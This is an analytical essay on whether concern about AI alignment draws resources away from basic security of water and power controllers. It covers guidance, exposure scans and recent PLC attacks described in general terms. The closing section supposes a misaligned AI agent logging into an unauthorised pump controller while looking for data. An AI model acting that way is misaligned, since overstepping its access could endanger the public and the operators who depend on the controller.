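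Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project after it took its new name, so the name doesn't show that Britain moved money from alignment to cybersecurity. The institute tests AI models and doesn't inspect infrastructure equipment such as pump controllers. The change clearly took attention away from bias and free speech. The institute also planned to work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises infrastructure operators. The two could therefore compete for specialists, as they could have before the change.

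Britain also kept working on infrastructure security. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article, describes 2026 British guidance on limiting the exposure of operational technology and reducing the damage from a break-in. In November 2025 the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security duties for essential services and their suppliers. The government had also promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but hadn't yet introduced a bill for them. If alignment was competing with infrastructure for lawmaking time, the infrastructure bill still reached Parliament first, though it might have got there sooner without the competition.

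### Did the dull guidance continue?

NIST, the US standards institute, is a useful place to look for competition between AI safety and infrastructure security because it works on both. It hosts the federal centre for testing advanced AI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and writes the country's main handbook on operational technology (OT) security.

NIST asked for suggestions on the handbook in January 2026 and released a draft of the fourth edition on 21 September, three years after it finished the third. The previous revision was slower. NIST published the second edition in 2015 and didn't release a draft of the third until 2022, about seven years later. A neglected programme doesn't usually speed up its revisions, but one faster revision doesn't rule out that concern about AI alignment diverted attention from the handbook, since NIST might otherwise have been faster still.

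AI doesn't seem to dominate the contents either. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) listed artificial intelligence as one of nine technologies that the new edition might cover, including cloud computing and 5G. The main updates NIST announced in September don't mention AI. They include new material on water systems and fuller advice on keeping track of devices and monitoring networks.

Other basic guidance came out in the same year. In June, NIST published three designs for secure remote access at water utilities of different capacities, according to Eurasia Review. NIST also released a draft guide to help factories recover from attacks. In April, despite its staff losses, CISA led work on a guide that recommends device inventories, separated networks and safer remote access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security*.

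Some federal experts have certainly spent time on AI in industrial systems. American and allied agencies published guidance in December 2025 for operators who use it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. That is mostly a matter of AI adoption and security, and it is aimed at the very people who run pumps and power plants. (Anyone who hopes to measure the shift by counting documents should be careful with keywords. A September 2026 order from President Trump tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

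Publishing guidance is also easier than carrying it out. On 30 September 2026, GAO reported that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met requirements to list their own networked OT and similar devices, two years after the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. CISA can issue binding security orders to many federal agencies but not to private or local operators. A town can therefore ignore even good guidance, and if it follows the guidance, it still needs someone to do the work.

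### Inside the security team

Diversion could also happen inside a utility without any change in law or the federal budget. For example, a manager might ask a security engineer to look into AI, and she might stop checking remote connections as a result. The best evidence would be a survey of how many hours security teams have moved, from which tasks and to which kind of AI work. There doesn't seem to be one for OT teams.

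The closest evidence is a survey that Takepoint Research carried out for two security vendors and a trade publication. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports the results without giving a sample size. Almost 88% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Nozomi sells OT security, so the 88% figure deserves some caution, particularly as it includes respondents who were only planning to use AI.

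Those percentages measure interest in AI tools, which may save time as well as use it. The most common use was detecting threats, at 33.8%. If the software sorts through alarms that an engineer used to read herself, she may have more time for passwords, but installing it may also take her a month. She would count as an AI user in the survey either way.

Another problem is that its question about priorities doesn't measure concern about AI alignment. About 20% of respondents called attacks on "AI systems or operational data" a top-tier risk, and another 43% called them an emerging priority. An engineer who feared that someone would falsify the water level in her tank could give either answer even if her plant used no AI, because the level is operational data. Even an engineer who meant AI would be concerned with protecting it from attackers, which is AI security.

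On a question closer to alignment, only 11.9% of respondents had formally checked which AI decisions could directly disrupt operations or affect machinery and safety systems. Such a check would include asking whether an AI agent that schedules pumps could run the tank dry. If the figure is typical, at most about one organisation in eight had completed such a review, and some of those reviews would have been about intruders or faulty data rather than alignment. The other organisations could still have spent time on informal checks. But only 5% had an AI agent in full use for OT security, so most teams had no such agent to supervise.

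The consultant who found it hard to sell advice on long-term AI safety has the impression that security staff in general don't necessarily reject worries about loss of control, but that nobody pays them to work on the problem.

A better survey would record each team's weekly hours on basic security before and after it took on AI work. It would have separate answers for protecting AI products, defending against AI-assisted hackers and checking whether an AI system does what its operators intend. It would also have to cover new hires and contractors, who might make up for the lost hours.

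## Why operators connect essential systems to public networks

Someone connected each exposed pump controller to the internet, usually for a reason. According to the strongest version of the diversion claim, concern about catastrophic AI can be that reason. The concern would then lead an operator to create a new weakness, which is worse than distracting her from fixing an old one.

### Neglect, trust and fear

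Worry about AI could lead to an exposed pump in at least three ways.

The simplest explanation is neglect. For example, a utility's manager might spend the autumn preparing for a rogue AI that hacks into the control network. Meanwhile, a contractor fits a cellular modem at a pumping station so that he can service it from home, and nobody checks whether strangers can now reach the PLC. Worry about AI wasn't the reason for installing the modem, so neglect can explain only why an unsafe connection stays in place. To confirm neglect, an investigator would want a work plan in which an AI exercise replaced a check of outside connections, and ideally a similar utility that held no such exercise and found its modem.

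When operators overlook a modem, it is usually because nobody documented it, and this would happen even if managers had never heard of rogue AI. In July 2026 CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors may install cellular modems without documenting them or including them in routine scans, according to *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) by Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. A researcher at the security firm Forescout told Infosecurity Magazine that some equipment has been "30 years in the ground" with an internet address that its owners don't know about.

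Alignment research could also do harm by reassuring the manager. If he believes that AI companies have made their models safe, he may let an AI agent change the pump's set points from a supplier's data centre. This is a stranger explanation, because it depends on other people's worry about alignment making him relax. If he were worried himself, he would be less willing to hand over the pump. A purchasing memo would be good evidence for this explanation if it cited a developer's alignment tests as the reason for approving a connection that the security engineer had opposed, but not if it mentioned only the electricity bill.

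Fear of hackers who use AI could also lead a manager to buy a service that monitors the control network for intruders and needs an outside connection. In *The Old Ways Aren't Working* (Rashid, 2021), Dave Masson of the security company Darktrace recommends AI that learns how industrial equipment normally behaves and blocks anything unusual. But he recommends it as a defense against ransomware, and he tells readers that "Skynet isn't going to happen, so forget about that", referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films. The article doesn't describe a customer who opened a connection to use the product. Confirming this route would require a purchase record mentioning AI-assisted attackers, along with network diagrams from before and after the purchase that showed a new way in. Even that would be evidence about fear of hacking, and only indirectly about concern over alignment.

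The official guidance, internet scans and operators' own accounts described below contain no case of any of the three. Such cases may exist, since utilities rarely publish their purchasing memos, but these sources provide no example to support the strongest version of the diversion claim.

### Schneier's question

In March 2012 a news article described a closed briefing at which US senators learned how one power company employee could disrupt New York City's grid by clicking an email attachment. In *Hacking Critical Infrastructure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) asked why the obvious solution wasn't to take the grid's critical computers off the public internet.

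He left the question open, and his readers answered it. Several said that they worked, or had worked, with such systems.

- One utility employee said that his company already kept its office and control networks apart but couldn't isolate the controls completely. It bought and sold electricity in a market where prices changed every five minutes, and it would be at a huge disadvantage without that data.
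- A former developer of industrial control systems said that most clients "would plug directly into a cable modem to save on communications cost". His employer had paid him to take security out of the specifications, and he had kept an email telling him not to use passwords at all. He thought clients had little reason to object, because they would bear almost none of the cost of investigating a break-in.
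- Another former utility worker had recommended keeping the control system off the internet when his company moved it to internet protocols. Nobody listened, "all the way to the CIO".

A reader who claimed no such experience asked how the risk of being hacked compared with the risk that nobody in the office would know how to fix a breakdown. That is a fair question for a pumping station, which can break down in the middle of the night.

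These are anonymous blog comments, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to write them. But the commenters gave specific reasons, and did so more than a decade before extinction by AI became a mainstream subject. So concern about alignment can't have started the practice of connecting essential systems to public networks, whatever effect it has had since.

### What the connections are for

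Later accounts give much the same reasons. According to Hammer, anyone who wanted to change a plant's chemical dosing thirty years ago had to go into the building. Now the operator can log in from home and the vendor from another state, which saves trips and lets two people run a plant that used to need six. *Exposed Infrastructures*, a 2022 conference paper, notes that owners of dams, buildings and solar plants commonly maintain them through internet-connected devices made for remote management.

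Operators also connect systems to collect data. Hammer describes a substation transformer that samples its own oil, measures the gases that indicate a coming failure, and streams the results to the manufacturer's website. Suppliers have moved software to the cloud, too. Scott McKinnon of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that a modern OT system "will probably have a cloud control plane", meaning the software used to manage the equipment runs outside the plant.

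None of these accounts is a survey of operators, so they can't show what share of connections each reason explains, but the scans offer some hints. Censys finds about 70% of exposed industrial hosts (devices with their own internet address) on consumer and mobile networks. It explains that substations, pump houses and remote wells often have no staff, and that a cellular link may be the best or only way to reach them. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, looked at 4,131 hosts whose responses identified them as equipment from the manufacturer Rockwell Automation. About a third were actually cellular modems with the controller behind them.

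Seasonal data also support this explanation. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) reports that the industrial software the company finds online most often is Niagara, which people mostly use to run heating and cooling in buildings. Niagara's exposure peaks in the northern summer, when crews install and service that equipment.

All this suggests that remote access and maintenance account for a large part of the exposure, but scans are biased towards finding those uses. A scanner detects devices that accept incoming connections from unknown computers, and a transformer that only sends out readings doesn't need to accept any. Data collection and cloud services may therefore be much more common reasons for connecting than the scans indicate.

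### Counting exposed devices

A scanner sends a short message to a very large number of internet addresses and records the replies. Industrial controllers use their own communication protocols, such as Modbus, so a reply in Modbus suggests that the scanner has found a controller. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan continuously and let others search the results.

The published totals depend heavily on who is counting. Kopriva (*It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, 2024) compared several scanning services with his own figures from three years earlier. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (*All that Glitters is not Gold*, 2025) counted an address only if it completed a proper exchange in an industrial protocol. Rodda and Mavroudis (*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, 2025) searched Shodan for particular protocols.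 Umbelino (*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, 2026) reports monthly totals from the security company Bitsight. For an early figure, Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry* cites 2011 work by a researcher named Leverett. Censys (2026) gives the most recent count.

| Period | Count | What the scanner counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Over 7,500 | Devices that Leverett found through Shodan | Forescout |
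| May 2021 | 74,200 (Censys), 80,800 (Shodan) | Devices using common industrial protocols | Kopriva |
| April 2024 | 106,200 (Censys), 111,100 (Shodan), 61,700 (Shadowserver) | Much the same, by each service's own rules | Kopriva |
| 2024 | About 129,000 | Hosts running industrial services, minus likely mistakes | Censys |
| 2024 to early 2025 | About 150,000 | Addresses that completed an exchange in one of 17 protocols | Mladenov and colleagues |
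| 2025 | 68,243 | Shodan results for 15 protocols | Rodda and Mavroudis |
| 2025 | About 170,000 a month | Different addresses seen each month, 13 protocols | Umbelino |
| Early 2026 | About 134,000 | Same as Censys' count for 2024 | Censys |

The figures in the column don't form a trend, and exposure didn't fall by half and then more than double in 2025. Counts can vary widely depending on the search, even within the same database. Shodan's own label for industrial systems returned 111,100 devices in 2024, while the search for 15 protocols returned 68,243 a year later.

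Other counts are more extreme. Palo Alto Networks counted nearly 20 million exposed devices "related" to operational technology in 2024, presumably using a much broader definition. For *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, Comparitech scanned for a single port that Modbus devices commonly use, excluded cloud servers and apparent imitations, and found only 179 devices. Censys had found 54,770 Modbus devices in 2024, according to Kopriva.

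Some of the visible devices are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study intruders. Mladenov and colleagues looked for signs such as known honeypot software and an implausible number of open ports. They classed about 15% of their industrial addresses as honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, with shares as high as 92% for some protocols. If the total was about 150,000 on both occasions, between 112,000 and 128,000 of the addresses were real. Cheek found 42 supposed Rockwell controllers on rented cloud servers, all with the serial number 0xdead1337, whereas real controllers are physical devices with unique serial numbers.

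A real device may also be less important than it sounds. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* found more than 40,000 exposed industrial devices in the United States. Over half used protocols for controlling buildings, which left 18,000 that were more likely to run industrial equipment. An intruder who reaches a building's controls might make an office uncomfortably warm, though in a hospital that could be serious. One site can also appear many times. Cheek grouped 434 American hosts by neighbouring addresses and found 285 probable installations, one of which accounted for 19 hosts. He stresses that this sort of scan can't show what a device controls or whether it has a password.

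Scans also miss exposed devices. The devices in *Exposed Infrastructures* don't use industrial protocols, so an ordinary scan for those protocols doesn't find them. Other devices are online only some of the time. Cheek counted 1,512 Rockwell controllers at one moment and 2,810 over a month, and changes of address don't explain most of the difference. A utility that checks once and finds nothing may have checked while the connection was down.

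### Did exposure rise with concern about AI?

The totals are unreliable, but counts repeated with the same method can still show a change. If concern about AI leads many operators to connect their equipment, exposure should have grown faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or after the public warnings about human extinction from AI in spring 2023.

Most of the growth in the number of industrial devices exposed to the internet seems to predate ChatGPT, so it does little to support the claim that concern about AI alignment diverts attention from basic cybersecurity. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 industrial devices for four years and found that the exposed population was growing. Shodan and Censys both recorded about 30,000 more devices in 2024 than in 2021, but Kopriva's Shodan data show that the number jumped soon after May 2021 and then stayed around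 100,000.

Growth since then has been modest. Censys' total rose by about 4% between 2024 and early 2026. Umbelino's peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year, although he had expected it to pass 200,000. Exposure of four kinds of industrial product that had interested Iranian hackers fell by between 2.8% and 30.9% from June 2025 to March 2026, according to Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026). In the United States, exposure fell by 47% from 2017 to 2024, according to Forescout, but Kopriva notes that one scanning service recorded a much smaller decline.

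Only Palo Alto Networks' count changed as the claim would predict, rising from 6 million devices in 2023 to 20 million in 2024. The company calls this a 332 percent surge, but those figures give a rise of about 233 percent. If 14 million industrial devices had really been added, others should have noticed, so the increase more likely reflects a change in what the company's scanner could recognise.

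This evidence cannot rule out a small effect. Censys' 4% is about 5,000 hosts, whereas the rising share of honeypots that Mladenov and colleagues found would alone amount to some 15,000 addresses. A few hundred utilities could have connected pumps because of concern about AI alignment without visibly changing the totals, particularly if others were disconnecting theirs. But the timing is evidence against such concern being a major cause of exposure.

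### AI as a reason to connect

Wanting to *use* AI is a more plausible cause. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), which CISA issued with partners from six other countries, explains how an AI project can add connections to a plant that had few.

The agencies give the fictional example of an operator who wants to predict a generator's failure 30 days in advance, hoping to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The predictive model needs the generator's maintenance records and a large flow of sensor readings in near real time. The readings can stay inside the plant if the model runs on a computer there, but if it runs in a supplier's cloud, the plant has to send them out over a link that it may not have had before.

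An operator may also acquire such a link without planning an AI project. The agencies say some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that "may require internet connectivity to function". A utility that replaces a worn-out controller could find that the new one needs an internet connection. The agencies also warn that suppliers may not be open about functions that connect to outside systems, and that AI can introduce "new, remotely accessible, internet-exposed attack paths".

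How much danger this adds depends on which way the information travels. Suppose a town wants AI to schedule its pump:

1. The station sends the tank level out every few minutes, a model in the cloud suggests a schedule, and the operator types it in herself. Nothing outside needs access to the PLC.
2. An AI agent in the cloud writes new set points to the PLC directly. It needs a path inwards, and an intruder who took over the agent or its account could use the same path.

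CISA and its partners prefer something like the first arrangement. They encourage operators to push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also suggest that operators ask whether a product can work on site or without a constant internet connection, and insist on the right to switch off its AI features. An operator who follows this advice can adopt AI without putting a controller on the public internet.

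The agencies list efficiency, productivity, better decisions, lower costs and a better customer experience as benefits for operators. Schneier's readers gave similar reasons for connecting the grid. These benefits could all persuade a manager who had never heard of alignment. If he were worried about alignment, he would presumably be more in favor of having an off switch and a human operator.

Critics can still argue, as Khlaaf and Myers West do, that talk of existential danger speeds up AI adoption. Researchers could test this by repeating the Zurich headline experiment with utility managers and asking whether they would approve an AI scheduler that needed a cloud connection. If managers who had read about extinction approved it more often, critics would have their first real evidence for the link. However, the managers would only be answering a survey, while approving a real connection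 would require money and a contractor.

Careless adoption of AI is visible elsewhere on the internet. Censys finds more than 294,000 addresses that expose at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. These tools are programs for running and connecting language models, not industrial controllers, and the count doesn't suggest that their owners installed them out of worry about AI. The number of exposed industrial hosts hardly changed by comparison. However, most of the connections that AI adds to a plant may be outgoing, and a scan wouldn't show those.

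### Calls to disconnect

Worry about AI can also lead people to recommend disconnecting essential systems from public networks. One writer imagines malware that runs a language model across thousands of hijacked phones and laptops and rewrites itself whenever antivirus software destroys part of it. He proposes taking power plants, water purification stations and nuclear facilities off the web and putting them on small private networks. Their links to the rest of the world would carry only messages about the length of a tweet, which would be too short to transmit the malware.

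People worried about alignment can't easily cite him in support, because he is optimistic about advanced AI in general and the villains in his story are human hackers. There is also no sign that any utility has taken his advice. Still, his alarming story about AI leads him to the same conclusion Schneier reached in 2012, that critical systems should be off the public internet.

A reader objected that the writer was proposing a major safety policy "regardless of the details", and that it would be better to listen to the people responsible for power plant safety. The utility employee who answered Schneier had given one such detail, the electricity price that changed every five minutes. A price would fit in a tweet, but the vendor's remote repair session would be much harder to accommodate because it needs to send commands in and get readings back.

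## What recent attacks on infrastructure exploited

Between 2023 and 2026, intruders tampered with water pumps, a storage tank and a dam valve through remote connections that operators or their contractors had installed. The table covers four incidents and one longer campaign. In all five, a controller or its control screen was reachable from the internet with weak protection or none.

| Case | Exposed equipment | Missing protection | Physical effect | Recovery | Who did it |
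|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | PLC with a built-in screen | New password, firewall | Defaced screen, no known effect on supply | Manual operation | Iranian state affiliates, according to US and Israeli agencies |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | Remote login to a tank's controls | Probably a strong password | Tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes | Manual operation | Pro-Russian group, which claimed it |
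| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | Web control panel for a dam valve | Probably a strong password | Extra water released for four hours, no damage | Owner closed the valve | Pro-Russian hackers, according to Norway's security service |
| Campaign in several US sectors, since March 2026 | PLCs from at least three manufacturers | Firewall or secure gateway | Altered programs, false readings, some disruption | No public details | Iranian-affiliated group, according to seven US agencies |
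| Minnesota and other states, July 2026 | Small Rockwell PLCs, often on cellular modems | Secure gateway, passwords | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Manual operation, from hours to much longer | Iran suspected, not confirmed |

### Pennsylvania, Texas and Norway

The water authority in Aliquippa reported the break-in on 25 November 2023, according to MeriTalk. The intruders had replaced the display on a programmable logic controller (PLC) with an anti-Israel message because an Israeli company made the device. It was one of the controllers that came with the password "1111". The authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA knew of no risk to the drinking water.

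FBI, CISA and partners' *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) attributes the attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It concludes that they likely got in because the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) were exposed to the internet and still had the default password. The hackers compromised at least 75 devices. On some of them, they also replaced the controller's program with malicious code, which investigators were still finding in 2026.

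In Muleshoe, the intruders got in through a remote login to the software that controlled a water tank, the city manager told CNN. Staff disconnected the software and ran the system by hand. A group called the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the attack, and the US Treasury sanctioned two of its members in July 2024. The Treasury said the overflows in Muleshoe and nearby Abernathy had wasted tens of thousands of gallons of water. Nobody seems to have published what password protected the tank, but a federal advisory that spring on similar attacks by pro-Russian hackers described default passwords, weak passwords and logins without a second proof of identity.

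Intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 litres a second above the required minimum flow. Nobody noticed for four hours, and about 7.2 million extra litres flowed out. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so nothing flooded. The owner thought the probable cause was a weak password on the valve's control panel. In August 2025 the head of Norway's security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers, an accusation Russia's embassy denied.

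All three attacks did little harm, though this was partly luck. The same open valve above a narrower river could have flooded somebody's house.

### The warning of April 2026

The next campaign did more to the controllers. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and partners, 7 April 2026) says that the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to reach exposed PLCs. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and changed or deleted parts of them. They also falsified what operators saw on their screens.

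An update on 22 July added that some of these changes had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns. At one victim, the new program kept the equipment's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. After such a change, the pump at a station like the one described earlier could still fill the tank but fail to stop at four metres, while the operator's screen showed a normal level.

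This case required the most technical skill of the five, because the attackers had to understand the victim's program well enough to alter it. They still gained access by ordinary means. The agencies state that they are "not highlighting a new vulnerability" and call the targeting opportunistic. They report operational disruption and financial loss for only a few victims and don't explain how those victims recovered.

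### July 2026

Four days after that update, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, an operator found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control, while residents used less water and drew on a local tank, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Plymouth lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater stations but kept them running by hand.

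The attackers used a crude method. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), they changed the PLCs' network addresses so that the operators' screens could no longer connect to them, and set new passwords to lock the operators out. The alert describes the attackers as "turning on and setting passwords", which suggests at least some of the controllers had no password before the attack.

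The harm depended on what each PLC did. A utility that lost a PLC used only for monitoring had to send someone to check the tank, but one that lost a pump's PLC could lose pressure. Untreated groundwater can then seep into the pipes, and the utility has to tell people to boil their water. CISA (2026) confirmed that the attacks led to boil-water notices and sustained periods of manual operation. Some utilities evidently took much longer than Braham to recover.

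It is less certain who carried out these attacks. Investigators thought within days that Iranian hackers were probably responsible, according to a press report quoted in SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). In September, New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026) still called the government's attribution tentative. That same week, an FBI spokesperson declined to comment on the Iranian link, according to Combs's *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (2026). The Rockwell models in the July attacks differ from those in the April advisory, and most of the tampering was simpler. Either a second group carried out the July attacks, or the first group looked for easier targets.

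None of these official documents describes the use of AI, and all five attacks could have been carried out without it. An attacker doesn't need advanced skills or tools to get into a PLC with no password. The attackers may have used AI to write scripts or find targets faster, and federal agencies warned in August about AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers.

### The price of the missing protections

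Changing the passwords would probably have stopped the intruders in Aliquippa, Muleshoe and Bremanger. Changing one takes a few minutes and perhaps a drive to the site.

In response to the 2026 attacks, the agencies again mainly recommended taking the PLC off the public internet or putting it behind a secure gateway, which can check a second proof of identity even if the controller can't. Their cheapest recommendation is to turn the controller's switch to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. An engineer then has to turn the switch back for every update, which requires a site visit if the switch is physical. The "run" setting would have interfered with much of the Iranian-affiliated campaign, but probably not with the attacks on the Texan tank or the Norwegian dam, where the intruders used the operators' own controls and didn't need to reprogram anything.

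EPA (2026) says that improvements like these often need changes in procedure rather than expensive equipment, and it offers free assessments. But some improvements could still exceed a small utility's budget. Suppose a utility has ten remote sites, and an operator spends two hours on each, including travel, to set a password, save a backup and turn the switch. That takes 20 hours, or half a working week. A gateway at each site might need $800 of equipment and four hours of a contractor's time at $150 an hour, or $14,000 for all ten. These prices are guesses, but the total is nearly three times the $5,000 annual security budget imagined earlier.

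The utility could save the $14,000 by giving up remote access, but that can cost more in wages. Concord, New Hampshire, runs its treatment plant with less than half the staff it would need offline, according to New Hampshire Bulletin. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept this technology out of his own system because he thought keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

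Updating old controllers is even harder because the manufacturer has to certify each fix first. Utilities could save some money by sharing the work. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties. If a contractor installed the same unsafe modem for twenty towns, all of them are exposed, but the contractor knows where the modems are and can help the towns fix them together.

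### When somebody told the operators

The best evidence that modest attention to the basics works comes from an effort that began in October 2024, when researchers at Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities online, all running the same browser-based software. Of these, 95 required a login, 264 let anyone watch, and 40 let anyone with a browser take control (Cybersecurity Dive). EPA and CISA often find such screens through public search services (EPA and CISA, 2024), and an attacker could do the same.

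The manufacturer's first response to Censys was "polite but tepid". EPA was keener, and contacted both the manufacturer and the utilities, while Censys supplied the list and kept scanning to see what changed, according to IT Brew's *A cybersecurity firm uncovered hundreds of exposed national water facilities* (2025). SecurityWeek reports these results:

| When | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 300 screens viewable or controllable without a login |
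| Within nine days | 24% of the exposed systems secured |
| About a month later | 58% secured, after the manufacturer issued guidance on logins |
| May 2025 | Fewer than 20 screens still viewable or controllable without a login |

The count fell from 304 screens to fewer than 20, a drop of more than 93%. There was no comparison group, and some utilities would have fixed their screens anyway. But a general move to take industrial systems off the internet can't explain the improvement, because Censys' count of all exposed industrial hosts rose slightly between 2024 and early 2026. A screen can also drop out of a scan because it is temporarily offline, though it's hard to believe that happened to nearly all of them.

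The result may not apply to every pump. These utilities shared one product, so a single manufacturer could reach them all, and most of the screens already required a login to control anything. An undocumented modem has no such manufacturer to notify its owner, who may be hard to identify. The effort also measured exposure rather than attacks, so nobody knows how many break-ins it prevented.

Even so, a company with a list and an agency willing to make contact achieved this in seven months, without a new law or an advance in research. The lack of similar work elsewhere is therefore more troubling, and critics who think priorities are misplaced have something specific to ask for.

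### Why the weaknesses were still there

These attacks support part of the critics' case. Simple failures have been enough to shut down a treatment plant and make people boil their water. Anyone who thinks only of superintelligent machines as a threat to infrastructure is overlooking attacks that are already under way.

None of the attacks shows that concern about alignment caused the security failure. The official advisories explain how the intruders got in, but not why a password was missing or what the utility's staff had been doing instead. Others have offered familiar explanations. Joshua Corman, who runs a non-profit that helps utilities prepare for cyberattacks, told New Hampshire Bulletin that remote operation had spread without matching investment in security. The security company Tenable points to tight budgets and a lack of dedicated staff at small utilities, according to Help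 Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026).

Similar break-ins happened long before AI extinction became a mainstream worry in 2023, although all five cases date from after that. US prosecutors say that an Iranian hacker repeatedly got into the control system of a small dam in Rye, New York, in 2013. He could have opened its sluice gate if workers hadn't disconnected the gate for maintenance. The recent attacks coincide with wars involving Russia, Israel and Iran, which explain the attackers' choice of victims much better than any debate about AI does.

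Federal agencies told operators on 7 April 2026 to take their PLCs off the internet, about sixteen weeks before the attacks in Minnesota. So at least in this case, officials were paying attention to basic security, which also counts against one form of the diversion claim. The advice either didn't reach the people who could act on it, or reached people without the time or money to do so. More advisers at CISA might have helped, but the stated reasons for the agency's cuts had little to do with AI.

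An investigator could test for diversion directly by asking each victim in Minnesota what security work it had planned for the spring and whether an AI project had delayed it.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Only four of the 30 or more affected places in Minnesota described their problems publicly in the first days, so the known details come from about one in eight at most. One of the four, Maple Plain, withheld some information for security reasons. National figures also took weeks to emerge. The FBI knew of seven affected states on 30 July, and Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) soon reported at least 12. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), though that count may include systems that kept working.

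Even public accounts can conflict. NPR lists Clayton County, Georgia, among the places with outages and says the county briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed. Data Privacy and Security Insider says Georgia reported no disruption or public health concern. The station may have failed for another reason, or the state may have been describing different systems.

The missing incidents probably differ from the reported ones. A hacker who defaces a screen or posts a video wants an audience, and an operator will notice when a PLC locks her out. But someone who copies a plant's diagrams and leaves everything running may never appear in the record. Known incidents therefore probably overrepresent simple, conspicuous attacks and make default passwords look like a larger share of the total danger than they are.

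Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state, is the clearest example of attackers who stay hidden. In a February 2024 advisory, the agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure during a future crisis, and said it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It got in through flaws in routers, firewalls and VPN equipment, including some the manufacturers didn't yet know about. Once inside, it used stolen passwords and the computers' own administrative tools, so its activity looked much like an employee's.

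Basic precautions would have been less reliable here. Nobody can install a fix for a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't discovered, and a strong password doesn't help once an intruder has stolen it. The group got in through the firewalls and VPNs that keep strangers away from a PLC, so the $14,000 of gateways would need regular updates too. Separate networks and a second proof of identity would still have slowed the group down.

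One of its victims was the public electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility learned of the intrusion in November 2023, when the FBI telephoned. Dragos, which investigated, found that the intruders had been in the network for more than 300 days. The Register later reported that they had entered through a firewall that a contractor hadn't updated, so in this case a basic measure might have worked. But once they were inside, finding them took people who could distinguish their activity from that of legitimate staff.

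Such people are much scarcer than people who can change a password. If work on AI does take labour away from infrastructure security, it is more likely to weaken the hunt for groups like Volt Typhoon than to stop a town from replacing the password "1111".

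## How alignment and infrastructure security affect each other

If the password to a programmable logic controller is "1111", an AI agent can get in as easily as a foreign hacker. Alignment and basic security can therefore prevent some of the same accidents, though each also prevents harm that the other can't. Different people usually pay for the two kinds of work.

### An agent finds a pump

Suppose a journalist asks an AI agent how much water a town uses at night. The town doesn't publish the figure, but the agent comes across the programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station and could work out the answer from the pump's running times. Nobody has authorised the agent to log in to the PLC, so an aligned agent would leave it alone and report that it couldn't find the figure, while a misaligned one might try to log in anyway.

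| | Protected PLC | Exposed PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned agent | The agent does no harm, and most human intruders fail too | The agent does no harm, but a human intruder can still get in |
| Misaligned agent | The agent probably fails, unless it finds a flaw in the protection | The agent gets in and may change something while looking for the figure |

A secure gateway in front of the PLC works regardless of the user's motives. It can stop a misaligned AI agent, a criminal, a spy, or a contractor who has typed the wrong station's address, whereas alignment would help only with the AI agent.

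But a gateway offers little protection against an agent that the utility itself has installed. An agent that schedules the pump already has a login and can run the tank dry without breaking into anything. A fixed lower limit on the tank level would contain the damage, as would a simple float switch that starts the pump regardless of the agent's orders. Better alignment would make these safeguards less likely to be needed.

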